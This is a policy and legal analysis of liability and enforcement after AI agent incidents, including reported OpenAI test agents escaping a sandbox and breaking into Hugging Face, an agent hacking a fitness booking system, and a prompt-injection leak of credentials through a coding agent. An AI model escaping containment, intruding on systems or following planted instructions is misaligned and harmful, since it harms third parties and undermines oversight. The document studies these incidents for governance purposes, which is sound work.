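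A company might argue instead that the agent, not the company, accessed the victim's server. Litigation between Amazon and Perplexity, whose browser agent shops for users, suggests that courts will look for a person or company behind the agent. Wu's commentary for a Harvard law journal describes how a district court barred Perplexity in March 2026 from using the agent to help Amazon customers shop. Ropes & Gray's *Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means for Agentic AI* (2026) reports a later ruling that, on the facts of the case, the user and not the AI tool accessed the site. It adds that who accessed a site may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the other company's servers. The Hugging Face incident involved no outside user, so the access looks like OpenAI's, but prosecutors would still have to prove that OpenAI intended that access.

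#### Whom prosecutors might pursue

Individual managers are unlikely defendants. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* argues that failing to catch an agent's errors is at worst negligence, which is not enough for crimes that require intent. Courts are also reluctant to imprison people for acts they did not commit, direct or know about.

The authorities have shown little interest in bringing a test case. Tucker reports that FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. The department would then have to decide whether to prosecute such a company as a warning to others.

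### Negligence

A civil negligence claim does not require anyone to have intended the attack. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a kind of harm the law compensates. According to Newsroom America, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, sees plausible grounds for a claim that OpenAI should have used a stronger sandbox and more monitoring.

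Lawfare, a legal publication, explains that a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have no contract with it. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* adds that as incidents become more frequent, it becomes easier to argue that they were foreseeable. OpenAI would struggle to call the July break-in unforeseeable after its agents' escape in May.

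OpenAI could reply that the agents escaped through a flaw nobody knew about. That defense is stronger against the complaint about the sandbox than the one about monitoring, because the agents were active at Hugging Face for days. The claimant might not have to explain how the model reached its decisions. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone.

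Proving the right kind of harm may be the hardest part. Lawfare describes the duty mainly in terms of injury to people and damage to property, but the harm from a break-in is usually financial, such as staff time, specialists' fees and lost business. Many American courts refuse to award compensation for purely financial loss in negligence cases. In 2019, for example, California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that lost income because of a huge gas leak nearby but suffered no physical damage. Hugging Face might argue that the agents damaged its servers or data, but its main losses may well have been financial.

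The CFAA lets victims sue for some financial losses, including the cost of responding to an attack. However, they have to prove a violation, which is difficult when no human intended the attack. The statute also expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software.

#### Liability without carelessness

Under strict liability, the claimant would not have to prove carelessness. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the AI laboratories to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. But American law generally makes tiger owners pay for injuries even if they locked the cage. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes a similar rule for advanced AI. A hosting provider and a user might be jointly liable for harm from testing or using a model, so a victim could recover the whole amount from either.

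Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. He still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

#### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face could have tested these theories in court but chose not to sue. Newsroom America reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, cited a lack of resources and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power. Delangue still calls the attack a crime. His decision is understandable, since suing a much richer company could take years and the law on financial loss is uncertain. But a lawsuit could have forced OpenAI to hand over internal records and produced a ruling for later victims to rely on.

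### Treating the agent as an employee

An employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them carefully. If courts applied the same rule to AI agents, Hugging Face would not have to show that OpenAI's testing was careless.

The first obstacle to assigning responsibility is that an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* (2026) explains that the legal term describes a relationship of trust in which one party has authority to act for another. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, a company is responsible for how it used the tool, so the question is again whether it was negligent.

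A court willing to extend the rule would have to decide whether the agent had committed a wrong and whether it was acting within the scope of its work. Some wrongs, such as taking another's property, themselves require intent. The scope condition is easier to meet than it looks, because employers are often liable for misconduct they have forbidden if the employee was trying to serve their purposes, and OpenAI's agents were trying to pass OpenAI's test. Axios gives a smaller example from Australia, where a man asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The agent was doing the job the man gave it, even though he had not asked it to break in.

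Baker McKenzie's *Legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) suggests examining the permissions, credentials and instructions that a company gave its agent. This works well for business agents with defined jobs, but less well when an agent uses stolen credentials, because the company never gave it those.

A company can also become responsible afterwards by ratification, which means knowingly accepting the benefit of an unauthorised act. If a shop learns that its agent copied a rival's confidential price list and then uses that list to set its own prices, the shop has ratified the theft and can no longer claim that nobody wanted the result.

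A California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove their case, and the company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault.

### Breach of contract

Intent hardly matters in a contract claim, because a party that breaks a promise is usually liable whether or not it meant to. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, thinks breach of a platform's terms may be "the most immediate legal hook" when an agent misbehaves there. It discusses an agent that reportedly broke the terms of GitHub, a code-sharing site, while the AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in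 the real world. That uncertainty would matter far more in a criminal trial than in a contract claim.

OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so the two companies presumably had a contract. To sue for breach of it, Hugging Face would have to show that its terms prohibited the intrusion and applied to agents using other people's credentials. It would also have to deal with any clause limiting damages. Victims without a contract, such as the hospital in the open-weight case, cannot bring this kind of claim.

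### Consumer protection and the official inquiries

Regulators have turned to consumer-protection law partly because it does not require them to prove that anyone intended a break-in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair business practices. To prove deception, it must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something important to them. To prove unfairness, it must show that a practice is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

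A laboratory that promised secure testing but did not provide it might be liable for deception. Unfairness is harder to prove when the direct victim is another company, although people whose data leaked might count as injured consumers. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of these general rules, so it more often obtains an order and seeks penalties if the company violates the order.

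*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the agency had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas demand evidence and are not findings that either company broke the law.

State attorneys general acted earlier. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reported on 3 August that 15 of them had told OpenAI to preserve evidence. Three weeks later, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a subpoena under Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. It also described a letter from a coalition of states demanding that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them safely. Because the letter was not a court order, it did not by itself oblige OpenAI to stop.

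Senator Josh Hawley has opened an investigation, and a group of House Democrats has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for their incident logs. Congressional committees can take testimony and publish findings, but they cannot award damages or bring charges.

#### California's lawsuit

California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then issued a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media* describes separate lawsuits that eight other states filed in October, but those are about whether OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safer than it was.

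The first of the two main claims in Bonta's complaint is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public. The complaint alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. To succeed on this point, the state has to show that OpenAI's conduct didn't match its promises, but it doesn't have to prove that anyone wanted to hack Hugging Face.

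The second claim is that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, a wrong that traditionally covers things like pollution and blocked roads. The state must show that the practices substantially and unreasonably interfere with a right that the public shares. This looks harder to prove, because the known victims are particular organisations. The state argues in its complaint that a future loss of control could endanger almost any product or service connected to the internet.

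OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office, but Bonta alleges that the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. The court has not yet tested either account.

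The fines may be small for a company of OpenAI's size. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each responsible defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each person affected. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them, which could matter much more than the fines.

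### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, so it can cover hosted agents that probably fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

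A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding this, courts must consider the product's cybersecurity and any ability it has to learn after release. Manufacturers can also be liable for failing to supply security updates. They may have to disclose evidence, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules would help someone who knows what an agent did but cannot explain why.

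However, the directive covers only some kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

Only individuals can claim under the directive. A family may have a good case if a hijacked agent deletes its photographs, but a company has no claim if the agent copies its customer database. The customers probably have no claim either, because the directive does not cover pure financial loss or invasion of privacy on its own.

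Most of the damage in the test cases therefore falls outside the directive. Hugging Face's losses are not covered because it is a company and because the research prototype that attacked it had never reached the market. In the open-weight case, the hospital cannot claim, and patients would need to show something like a recognised psychiatric injury. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which might protect the model's publisher.

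In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company attacked by an agent must therefore rely mainly on its own country's negligence law. Individuals can also claim compensation under EU data protection law, including for some non-financial harm, if an organisation failed to protect their personal data.

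### Who pays for a hijacked agent

If nobody can find the attacker behind a hijacking, the victims have to look for a responsible party among the companies behind the agent. If the agent in the Antigravity case was running on another company's model, for example, the customers whose data was at stake might have to consider that company too.

| Party | Its part in the leak | What an affected customer would have to prove |
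|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Wrote the hidden instructions | That the attacker deliberately used the agent to take the data |
| Programmer's employer (deployer) | Gave the agent access to the data | Poor protection of the data, or breach of a promise to keep it confidential |
| Google (agent provider) | Built an agent that could read outside pages and send data out | That reasonable safeguards were missing, or that the product was defective |
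| Model maker | Supplied a model that followed the hidden instructions | That the weakness was avoidable or a defect, and caused the leak |

The employer is the easiest party to sue because customers know who it is and may have a contract with it. In the EU, it also has duties to protect their data. Shumaker's *9 Insidious Ways that AI Agents Increase Your Risk* advises companies to keep credentials out of an agent's stored memory and to review information from untrusted sources before storing it. Customers could cite such advice as evidence of what a careful employer would have done.

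The employer would probably try to pass the cost on to Google. Google had warned users about this type of data theft, which helps it argue that the employer accepted the risk. But the warning also shows that Google foresaw the danger, and a court might ask why the agent could still send credentials to an unknown address. Software terms often limit what a business customer can recover, but they do not normally bind the employer's own customers, who never agreed to them.

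The model maker can say that all current models have this weakness and that Google chose which tools to connect. Google can reply that it could not repair a model someone else trained. Lior told Axios that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

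The Product Liability Directive would settle part of this argument if it covered the damage. Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to the victim because a criminal exploited the defect, and the makers of a product and of its defective component can each be liable for the full amount. But the directive does not cover leaked business data, so the parties must rely on contracts, negligence and data protection law. The employer probably pays first and recovers only what its contract with Google allows.

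### Does later liability change what happens at runtime?

Weil argues for liability on economic grounds in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). He says the price of an AI product does not reflect the harm it may do to outsiders, but a company that has to pay for that harm should take enough precautions to balance the risk. A company that expects to pay for its agents' break-ins has a reason to install monitoring before it starts a test, even though any judgment would come years later.

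This works only if victims can identify the company, sue and win. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic's models entered three organisations' systems during tests, and that two of the organisations had not noticed before Anthropic's review. Suppose a break-in costs its victim $3 million, one victim in three identifies the source, half of those sue, and half of the lawsuits succeed. The company would expect to pay $250,000 on average, so it would save money by not spending $1 million on monitoring that would have prevented the break-in.

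Liability can also encourage the wrong precautions. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, because a written risk analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. The analysis may make managers think harder about a test, but it does not stop an agent from attacking. And if repeated incidents create guilty knowledge, as Kajunju argues, a company may prefer not to look for them. Negligence law handles this better because a company can also be liable for risks it should have known about.

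Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. That doubt is justified if the aim is to deter the agent, which does not pay damages. It is weaker if the aim is to deter the company, which decides in advance what the agent can reach and who is on duty. At OpenAI in June, the prospect of a lawsuit would have helped only if it had already led managers to give an instruction to stop the run.

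If California wins the changes it wants, a court order could require OpenAI to supervise its tests in a specified way, and the state could return to court over a breach before any agent had harmed anyone.

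## Who can order a running agent to be stopped

California's lawsuit may take years. Even an emergency injunction requires a judge and a complainant who knows whom to name. Hugging Face did not know whose agents were on its servers until the attack was over. A regulator might act sooner, but only if it has the power to halt an agent as well as question the company behind it.

### Five kinds of power

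An authority's enforcement powers may include obtaining information, ordering a fix, withdrawing a product, imposing a fine or halting operation at once. Only halting operation reliably ends an attack already under way. A fix can take weeks to design. Withdrawal, as the AI Act defines it for systems, keeps a product from reaching new customers. A recall can include "disabling the use" of a system that customers already have, which is the closest the Act comes to a power to halt operation.

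| Power | National authorities in the EU (systems) | AI Office (models) | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | Yes, including inspections and sometimes source code | Yes, including access to the model | By subpoena, or voluntarily under the June 2026 executive order |
| Order a fix | Yes, mainly after finding a breach of the Act | Yes, but measures against systemic risk require an evaluation first | Usually through a court or a settlement |
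| Withdraw a product | Yes | Yes | No general power, but export controls had this effect in June 2026 |
| Fine | Yes | Yes | For breaches of particular laws or orders |
| Halt operation at once | Not expressly; an urgent recall comes closest | Not expressly; an urgent recall comes closest | Not expressly; an emergency court order comes closest |

### Who is responsible in the EU

National market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems, and the AI Office supervises general-purpose models. An agent is a system built on a model, so both may have authority over it. The original Act already gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider also made the underlying model. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that Article 75a, added by the Omnibus, transfers responsibility for enforcement against these systems to the AI Office, along with some of the national authorities' powers.

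The AI Office is responsible for Claude Code because it runs on Anthropic's own models, and for Antigravity when it runs on a Google model. If the user selects another company's model, a national authority may be responsible for the agent while the AI Office remains responsible for the model. A victim usually cannot tell from the intrusion which model was running, so they may not know which authority to call.

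The AI Office also depends on national authorities for physical enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research on EU enforcement finding that the Commission can penalize a company that refuses to cooperate, but needs national help to use force.

#### National authorities

National authorities can inspect premises without notice, demand documents and datasets, obtain source code under certain conditions, and buy a product to take it apart. Under Article 79, an authority that finds that a risky system breaks the Act must require the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days, or sooner if the authority decides. If the provider does nothing, the authority can restrict the system in its own country.

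These orders normally depend on a breach of the Act, and few of the Act's duties apply to an ordinary coding agent. Even for recruitment agents, the high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027. An authority that wanted to act against a coding agent today would probably have to use the Market Surveillance Regulation, the EU's general law on policing products. It provides for the recall of products that present a "serious risk", meaning one that requires rapid intervention, if no other measure would remove the risk. An authority could reasonably argue that this covers a coding agent, but legislators had unsafe goods in mind, and the authority would be making the argument for the first time during an emergency.

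The same regulation lets an authority act when a provider will not cooperate. If there is a serious risk and no other effective remedy, the authority can order content removed from an online interface or a warning displayed on it. If the provider ignores the order, the authority can require internet companies to restrict access to the interface. Gardhouse and colleagues read this power as covering APIs, the connections through which other software uses a hosted model. On that reading, an authority could have cut off the spies in the espionage case, along with every other customer who used the same connection. The power would not have affected OpenAI's agents, which were running inside OpenAI and did not need a customer's connection.

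#### The Commission and the model makers

The Commission has had enforceable powers over model makers since 2 August 2026, and exercises them through the AI Office. Under Article 91 it can request documents and information. Under Article 92 it can demand access to a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. Under Article 93 it can request measures ranging from a fix to a recall. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

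Article 93 is awkward to use against a misbehaving agent. The Commission can require a maker to mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model contains no such condition, so the Commission could legally take these harsher measures sooner. But they concern only a model's availability on the market, and OpenAI's research prototype was not on the market. To stop the tests themselves, the Commission would have had to order mitigation, which requires evaluating the model first.

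### How long an EU order would take

The table shows the ordinary procedure if a laboratory's agent breaks into a company on a Saturday and the AI Office decides that the laboratory must suspend its tests. The five days come from the Code of Practice and the ten working days from the Market Surveillance Regulation, whose rules on hearings also protect model makers. The other times are rough estimates.

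| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The laboratory realises its model was involved and files a first report | Up to five days after it becomes aware |
| The AI Office requests information and receives an answer | One to four weeks |
| The AI Office consults the AI Board, which represents EU countries, and evaluates the model | Three to eight weeks |
| The laboratory responds to the proposed measure | At least ten working days |
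| The Commission decides and the laboratory complies | One to two weeks |

That adds up to about two to four months. The Commission can skip the prior hearing if the matter is too urgent, and it does not need an evaluation to restrict a model that is on the market. With good evidence and determined officials, an order might then take a few days. It would still come long after a thirteen-hour attack had ended, but in time for a second or third attack.

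The office also has to learn of the attack. Gardhouse and colleagues list warnings from the Scientific Panel, whistleblowers and complaints among the office's sources of information, but only companies that build on a model have a formal right to complain to the AI Office about its maker. A victim can complain to a national authority, which does not supervise models, or write to the AI Office with no guarantee that anyone will read the message. The Act does not require either body to have staff on duty at night. NIS2 does require national cybersecurity response teams to be available at all times, but those teams mainly assist the victim and have no authority over a laboratory's tests.

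### What the AI Office has done since August

Events so far fit the slower estimate. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect and six weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Henna Virkkunen disclosed at a summit in Dublin in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received the requests, and said the Commission was ready "to take all necessary steps". No order to restrict a model appears to have followed by early December.

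The Commission took six weeks to make its first request. It had no enforcement powers until August, and by then the agents were no longer inside Hugging Face, so the Commission was investigating to establish what had happened and whether it could happen again. The delay would be harder to defend if the agents had still been active.

#### Staff and computing power

The AI Office reportedly had 125 employees in late 2025, against a target of 140. Both figures cover all six of its units, including one that promotes AI for social good. The experts who led drafting of the Code wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 working on the Act overall. Gardhouse and colleagues compare the office with METR, the private group that later examined OpenAI's models, which has about 30 employees who work almost entirely on the risks of agents. In a September 2025 draft law, Germany proposed 100 posts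 for its national authority, which would also have to run a help desk and a supervised testing programme.

Lower pay makes it harder for the AI Office to recruit. Its senior technical staff earn between $52,000 and $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute and $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. It is also unclear where the office would get the computing power to test a leading model, whereas the British institute has priority access to national supercomputers. Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint outside experts, who could fill some of these gaps, but the Commission would need contracts in place before an emergency.

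A halt order needs someone who can recognise an attack and someone with authority to sign the order. A small team on call might issue one more quickly than a large team that works office hours, so more money alone would not make the office fast.

### What the American executive order authorises

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order directs agencies to protect federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with industry on AI security. The order's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

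Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. This arrangement is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also sets up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to coordinate repairs to software flaws, which could leave an attacking agent with fewer ways in. But it neither authorises any official to halt an agent nor requires companies to monitor one.

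The president could not have created such a power by order alone. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that a mandatory permit system would need either a new statute from Congress or an existing one, which the order does not invoke.

The arrangement may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and that the administration reportedly cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, finds it unclear which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The limits on sharing matter in Europe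 because the AI Office may demand access to the same models.

It seems fair to call this a licensing system, because a company that has seen a rival's product taken offline will treat a request as an instruction. But licensing a model's release is a poor way to stop a running agent. OpenAI's agents, some of them using GPT-5.6 Sol, first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers three days after the reported clearance. Officials had considered a product with its safeguards on, but the attack came from an internal test with reduced safeguards and an unreleased prototype.

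### How export controls took two models offline

The administration has shown it can act within hours. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for selected defenders. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. According to an official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration first asked Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed.

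The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

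On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it ended the licence requirement, which had been in force for 18 days, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Users regained access to both models on 1 July.

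#### A law written for another purpose

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that officials had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says that nobody had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model before. Members of Congress wrote to the department on 18 June about what Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) called "a significant new application of export control authorities".

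The letter's lawfulness depends largely on whether someone who types a question into a hosted model receives an export. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, considered the legal framework plausible on its face. The model's weights are clearly technology, and some of its answers might be too, if they contain information needed to develop controlled hacking tools. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, and export controls have not traditionally covered the remote use of software. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

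The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after the text became available, is more sceptical. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined group of countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter restricted all foreign nationals. The department's earlier rules treat cloud computing as a service outside export control, and do not count "potential access" to technology as a release. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it enormous numbers of questions. The essay answers that people can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from its machine-readable version, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

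The sceptics' argument is stronger, at least for ordinary users. A company sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on them. The order took effect without delay despite its doubtful legal basis, because Anthropic complied first and disputed the facts afterwards.

#### Was the danger real?

Both sides have an interest in their versions. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government has not published the evidence outsiders would need to decide which version is right. If Anthropic's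 tests are right, the order removed an ability that attackers could easily have found elsewhere, while defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks.

Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Bills before Congress, including the AI Kill Switch Act, would create such powers. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, cites OpenAI's break-in as a reason for a kill switch.

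#### The same letter in the four cases

A similar letter in September 2025 would have stopped the spies in the espionage case, but it would also have shut out every other foreign user of Claude. Such a letter could have interrupted the Antigravity agent if it covered the agent's model and the programmer was a foreign national, but nobody would have known there was a reason to send it.

The letter behind the fastest government shutdown of an AI model so far would probably not have stopped the agents at OpenAI. It restricted access by foreign persons, and the agents were running on the company's own machines, so American staff could have kept the test going. The letter also relied on a power that covers customers, and the uninstructed attack involved no customers.

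### Open-weight models and attackers abroad

Every order discussed so far goes to a company that controls the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose this control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. The AI Office could tell a publisher to stop distributing a model, and hosting platforms could delete their copies. This would make the model harder for other criminals to find, but the criminal in the open-weight case already has a copy.

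Governments could instead act before open-weight models are published, but Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating them. The EU's AI Act faces fewer such obstacles, but enforcing it against publishers abroad can be difficult. The Commission can fine a foreign company that offers a systemic-risk model in the EU, but collecting the fine is hard if the company has no assets or customers there.

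Regulators have even less power over states. The Commission could have ordered Anthropic to act against the espionage campaign, but it could not have ordered the group behind the campaign to stop. If its members agree unanimously, the EU can freeze foreign hackers' assets and ban them from travelling. It first did so in July 2020, partly in response to the WannaCry attack of May 2017. Such sanctions may discourage later campaigns but cannot stop one already under way.

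European authorities also have little control over models that American companies host. Csernatoni and Pawlak take the June directive as evidence that a single government can abruptly reorganise access to the most capable models. European users lost Fable 5 without any European authority having a say. If a European authority needed an agent on American servers stopped overnight, it would depend on the company's cooperation or on help from the US government.

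### Hosts, network operators and police

Someone other than the developer may still be able to stop an agent. An agent needs a machine to run on and a connection to its target, and the companies that supply these can shut them off without understanding the model.

A cloud host can suspend a customer within minutes under its terms of service, which normally forbid hacking. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host that learns of illegal activity and does not act quickly can lose its protection from liability. The Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor customers, so hosts usually wait for a complaint. NIS2 lets national authorities give important cloud and telecoms companies binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident. An authority could try to use this power to stop a customer's agent, although its main purpose is to make these companies secure their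 own services.

Internet access providers have a narrower role. The EU's rules on equal treatment of traffic allow them to block connections when necessary to protect the security of the network or users' equipment, but only for as long as necessary. Providers can easily recognise a flood of requests, but an agent that logs in with a stolen password and copies files over an encrypted connection is hard to distinguish from an employee doing ordinary work.

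In the United States, police can ask a judge for a warrant to act on computers remotely. In April 2021 the FBI used one to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of private machines. Companies can seek emergency court orders, and Microsoft has used them since 2010 to seize internet addresses that criminals need to control infected computers. Both methods require investigators to identify the machines or addresses first, and they work best against operations that last for weeks.

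The victim can act fastest but has the narrowest power. It can disconnect its own servers without anyone's permission, though a hospital that did so might put its patients at risk. It generally may not break into the attacker's machine to switch off the agent, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar European laws make no general exception for self-defence.

If the criminal in the open-weight case had rented a server, a call from the hospital to the hosting company could have ended the attack in minutes. The criminal used privately owned machines, so only an internet provider or the hospital itself could have cut the connection. The provider had no reason to suspect anything, and the hospital's staff did not find out until morning.

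## What a duty to monitor running agents would have to contain

Someone has to be watching a running agent to stop it in time. The laws discussed so far contain parts of a duty to monitor agents, but no single law contains them all. The table divides this duty into seven elements and gives the closest existing rule for each.

| Element | Closest existing rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
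| Who watches | AI Act, Article 26 (deployers of high-risk systems); Code of Practice (signatories that build products on their own models) | Most coding and office agents; internal tests |
| What they record | AI Act, Article 12 (automatic logs for high-risk systems) | Whether the log must show every use of a tool |
| What triggers action | AI Act, Article 26 (reason to think the system presents a risk) | Which events give such a reason |
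| How fast they act | None with a time limit for stopping an agent | Minutes, hours or days |
| Who may interrupt | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (a stop button, and staff with authority) | Whether those staff need anyone's approval |
| How long they keep logs | AI Act, Article 26 (at least six months) | Logs that the deployer does not control |
| Who audits | Some US state laws on frontier AI (yearly outside audits) | Whether the auditor tests live monitoring |

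Article 26 appears in most rows, but it will not apply before December 2027 and will then cover only high-risk agents. Gardhouse and colleagues find that it is also weak because a provider can leave some oversight measures for the deployer to put in place, yet the Act does not clearly require the deployer to do so.

### Who should watch

Four parties could monitor an agent, and each has different information. The maker of a hosted model sees the model's input and output text. The agent's provider knows which tools the agent has. The deployer knows what the agent is supposed to be doing and which of its files are confidential. A cloud host sees machines and network traffic but usually doesn't know what they are being used for.

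The main duty should fall on whoever runs the agent, because that party can usually check an action before it happens. OpenAI ran the agent in the Hugging Face case, and the programmer's employer ran it in the Antigravity case, using software from Google. This duty would be useless in the espionage case, where the spies ran the agent. Makers of hosted models therefore need a separate duty to look for misuse by their customers, as Anthropic did when it discovered the espionage campaign. Cloud hosts are a poor choice because they understand the least about what an agent is doing, and EU law bars governments from imposing on them a general duty to monitor their customers.

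This division still leaves out the companies that make agents' tools. A firm whose plug-in sends emails for thousands of agents might be the first to notice that many of them are emailing the same unknown address. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that such firms are neither model providers nor system providers under the AI Act, and that the Act relies mainly on these firms' contracts with the providers of high-risk systems.

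### Rules that judge a sequence of actions

A person cannot approve every step of a fast agent, so software has to make most of the decisions. Kaptein and colleagues propose rules that judge each proposed action in the light of what the agent has already done. They call the agent's sequence of steps its path. A rule takes four inputs:

- the agent's identity, including its registered purpose
- the path so far
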